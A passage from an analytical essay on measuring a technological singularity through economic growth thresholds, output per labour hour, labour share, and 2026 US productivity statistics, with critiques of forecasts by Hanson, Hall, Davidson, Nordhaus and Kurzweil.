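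The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than one doubling under the old regime. That gives a fairly sharp criterion for the next change, which would have to be complete within about 15 years, the current doubling time. If it brought a similar speed-up, Hanson says, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures imply a slower range, from about 22 days (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

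He thinks machines that could replace human labour are the most likely cause, because wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries and a great improvement in any one small sector would barely matter. The forecast rests on two past transitions and on estimates that he admits get more speculative the further back they go. Roodman fitted much the same history with a single accelerating curve, which leaves no clear place for separate eras.

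J. Storrs Hall, who trained as a mathematician, never liked the word "singularity" because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he argues that more intelligence matters because it gets things done faster and more cheaply, whether it comes from AI, enhanced people or a person with a search engine. All of these make the economy more productive, so he proposes measuring the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, which would exclude improvements too small to affect the total.

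The standard growth equation gives a hyperbola for any positive ε, so Hall is wrong that feedback loops produce only exponentials. But he identifies a real problem in extending Hanson's series. Suppose every era lasts ten doublings and each is 60 times as fast as the one before. The industrial era then lasts 150 years, the next two and a half years and the one after that 15 days. All later eras would end within three years of the industrial one, so repeated jumps of constant size would again make growth infinite in a finite time. Hall avoids this by letting the speed-up shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, which makes the next doubling time one year. He expects growth of 70 to 100 per cent a year, after a shift lasting about a decade sometime between the 2020s and the 2040s. The factor of four fits the two past jumps but is otherwise a guess. Hall finds some support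 for a one-year doubling time in a comparison with the growth of information, which he calls "a shot in the dark". The number of scientific papers was doubling every 15 years before the industrial economy did, and computing now doubles about every year.

Tom Davidson (2021) sets a lower threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, where he calls growth explosive if gross world product rises by more than 30 per cent a year. He points out that the past supports two different expectations, because income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years.

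| Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Hall's forecast | 70% to 100% | 1.3 to 1 years |
| Hanson's forecast, with the smaller speed-up | 1,500% | 3 months |

### A probability instead of a threshold

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call a formal metric of how strongly AI's achievements support the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they treat as a necessary condition for the singularity. They list nine abilities, including learning, creativity, reasoning and initiative, and seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and a poker program's win over four professionals in 2017.

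Each ability starts with a probability of 50 per cent. For each milestone, Lara and colleagues judge how much it supports each ability, then update the probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, the ability to combine simpler skills into a higher intelligence reaches 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, after a program taught itself an Atari game. AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go then multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 1, or 92.3 per cent. No milestone supports initiative, so it stays at 50 per cent. The average over all nine abilities is 83.4 per cent.

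Anyone can compute the metric, and the published numbers do give that average. But the strength of each milestone is a personal judgement, so another team could follow the same steps and get a very different answer. An AI with no achievements would score 50 per cent. Averaging is also hard to justify, because a general intelligence presumably needs all nine abilities. If the abilities were independent, the probability of having all nine would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 14 per cent for the same final numbers, instead of 83.

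Lara and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not give a date for the singularity. It also does not measure how far away the singularity is, or output or labour.

### Output per hour in 2026

Output per human hour, q, is easier to check because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a version of it every quarter. Its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, showed that US output per hour outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. At that pace, it would double in about 33 years and rise tenfold in about 111. *Productivity and Costs* (2026) later raised the figure to 2.4 per cent, a routine revision that shortens the doubling time to about 29 years and the time to a tenfold rise by 14 years, to about 97.

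Neither figure is unusual. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent a year, which has raised output per hour more than fivefold. In the latest quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. That 2020 quarter was part of the rebound from the pandemic shutdowns, so a very fast quarter need not involve new technology.

Over the year, output rose by 2.6 per cent and hours worked by 0.2 per cent, and hours have risen by 0.4 per cent a year since the end of 2019. All the growth in q has therefore come from output, while H has moved slightly away from zero. In manufacturing, which makes goods in the everyday sense, output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and hours rose by 0.9 per cent.

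The labour share, by contrast, was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported 53.8 per cent for the end of 2025, a record low at the time. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the latest year, less than a third as fast as output per hour.

These figures allow a rough update of Nordhaus's third test. With labour's share at 52.7 per cent, the non-labour share is 47.3 per cent. At the trend he used, 0.47 points a year, the non-labour share would reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, or around 2096, close to his original answer. At the pace of the three quarters since the end of 2025, it would take about 22 years. Three quarters are far too few to establish a trend, and some of the change may be unrelated to machines replacing people. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7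 per cent in a year, which could reflect higher prices or weaker competition as well as automation.

### Kurzweil's forecasts against the record

Kurzweil, a well-known advocate of the singularity, wrote in 2001 that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation checked this against growth figures from 2002 to 2024 and found that growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

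Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1990s was a puzzle. If technology were replacing workers, the same output should take fewer hours and productivity should be rising sharply. He argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. Using a method that values people's time on Facebook at the minimum wage, he arrived at $287 billion for US users in 2020, far more than the company's revenue there. The foundation's review suggests a simpler reason, that extra computing power is worth less and less to people who already have plenty of it.

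Kurzweil could be right that the statistics miss something important. But if the gains never appear in measured output, ordinary growth would not be evidence against his theory, so the threshold would no longer test it.

The review also estimates how much growth would be surprising, by fitting a simple statistical model to US data from the end of 2020 through 2025 and projecting it to the end of 2027. A single quarter of 10 per cent annualised growth would fall well outside the range that should contain 99 per cent of outcomes, while a quarter of 5 per cent would not. If Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months came true, it would therefore be evidence of fundamental change. An OpenAI employee's forecast of just over 5 per cent in 2027 could come true without such a change. Five years of data dominated by a recovery are a weak basis for such a range, and the review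 itself makes an exception for rebounds from wars, epidemics and financial crises.

### Which signs would come first

Nordhaus describes the technological singularity as the point where people become "economically superfluous", meaning that they make no difference to economic performance. He comes close to the goods-per-hour proposal when he writes that going from two pilots to one doubles an aeroplane's labour productivity, but going from one to none, as in a drone, makes it infinite. That is true only of the labour on board, since drones still have operators, mechanics and builders. None of his six tests directly measures how many hours of work are necessary, that is, how much output would be lost if people stopped working.

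In his model, with an elasticity of 1.25, output without any labour would equal current output multiplied by the fifth power of capital's share.

| Capital's share of income | Output lost if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|
| 47.3%, as in US nonfarm business now | 98% |
| 80%, Nordhaus's level for 20% growth | 67% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% |

An economy at Nordhaus's threshold would still lose two-thirds of its output without its workers, so the singularity in growth would arrive long before people became superfluous. The calculation assumes competitive markets, in which capital's share reflects what capital contributes, and a value for the elasticity that nobody has established.

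The first sign that human labour was becoming unnecessary would probably appear in particular supply chains, where output would hold steady or rise while the total hours behind each good fell towards zero. Those hours would have to include suppliers' hours, to rule out firms that had merely outsourced the work. Labour's share of income across the whole economy would fall next. In Restrepo's example economy, it falls almost to zero while people work as many hours as before. Total hours worked would fall later, because displaced workers find other jobs for as long as there are any.

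Rapid growth starts at once in Restrepo's example, but it can take many decades to arrive in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Growth could therefore stay below the threshold while machines took over one task after another.

Each sign can also have other causes. A falling labour share may reflect monopoly profits. Hours may fall because people prefer leisure, and the review of Kurzweil cites research suggesting that better video games have reduced the hours young men work. Output should then fall too, unless machines make up the difference. Strikes and public holidays could help to tell these cases apart, because each missing hour should reduce output by less as labour becomes less necessary. Stockpiles would hide some of the loss, however.

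The US figures for 2026 show a record low labour share, rising hours and ordinary productivity growth. Early automation might produce this pattern, but a rise in profit margins would produce it too.

### A tenfold rise in ten years

A threshold could require q to rise tenfold within ten years. The time limit is needed because, at the average growth rate since 1947, US output per hour will pass ten times its 1947 level in about 2053 without anything unusual happening. A tenfold rise in ten years requires growth of 25.9 per cent a year, more than ten times the current rate. Output per hour would then double every three years, so an observer could notice the change before the ten years were up.

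An economy could meet this threshold in very different ways.

| Output after ten years | Annual change in output | Hours after ten years | Annual change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | +25.9% | Unchanged | 0% |
| 5 times as much | +17.5% | Half | −6.7% |
| Unchanged | 0% | One-tenth | −20.6% |
| Half | −6.7% | One-twentieth | −25.9% |

In the first case people work as much as ever, and in the last the economy has shrunk by half. A finite threshold for q needs the same floor under output as the infinite version, and a separate condition on hours if it is meant to capture the end of human work. Whether an economy passes the threshold also depends on how statisticians add up different goods. In the earlier economy with light and care, two populations with the same machines and hours but different tastes could get opposite results.

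### Whether it matters that the number is arbitrary

Nothing special happens when growth goes from 29 to 30 per cent, or when output per hour goes from 9.9 to 10 times its old level, so thresholds like these are arbitrary. The main advantage of a definition based on divergence is that it relies on zero hours of human labour, a point that nobody had to pick.

The choice of threshold matters less when the change is more abrupt. On a hyperbola with ε = 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the years left until the singularity. Growth passes 20 per cent five years before the singularity, 30 per cent about three years and four months before, and 100 per cent one year before. People using thresholds between 20 and 100 per cent would therefore date the event within four years of each other. In the late stages of Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates more gently, taking about 7 years to rise from 20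 to 30 per cent and about 22 years to rise from 20 to 100 per cent.

The choice of threshold matters most if growth speeds up and then levels off. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow by at most 20 to 30 per cent a year. If growth levelled off at 25 per cent, it would stay above Nordhaus's threshold but never reach Davidson's.

An advantage of thresholds is that claims about them can be checked and found false. Nordhaus's tests gave mostly negative results, and Kurzweil's early forecast was wrong, whereas no observation could refute the claim that a gradual singularity has already begun. The claim that goods per hour diverge as hours fall to zero can also be checked in principle, but only when the last person stops working.

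The more serious objection to growth thresholds is that they measure the wrong thing for this purpose. The machine economy that grows by 10 per cent a year would pass none of them, even though nobody in it works. A threshold for hours worked would fit the proposal better. For example, it could require that people worldwide work less than 1 per cent of today's hours while output stays at least as high. The 1 per cent is as arbitrary as Davidson's 30 per cent. If hours halved every year, they would fall below 10 per cent of today's level after 3.3 years, 1 per cent after 6.6 years and 0.1 per cent after 10 years.

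An economy could meet such a threshold and still have ceremonial signatures and a million musicians, because together these would take far less than 1 per cent of today's working hours. An economy whose hours kept halving without reaching zero could also meet it. Checking the threshold would require better statistics than exist now, because the US productivity figures cover only one country's business sector and leave out housework.
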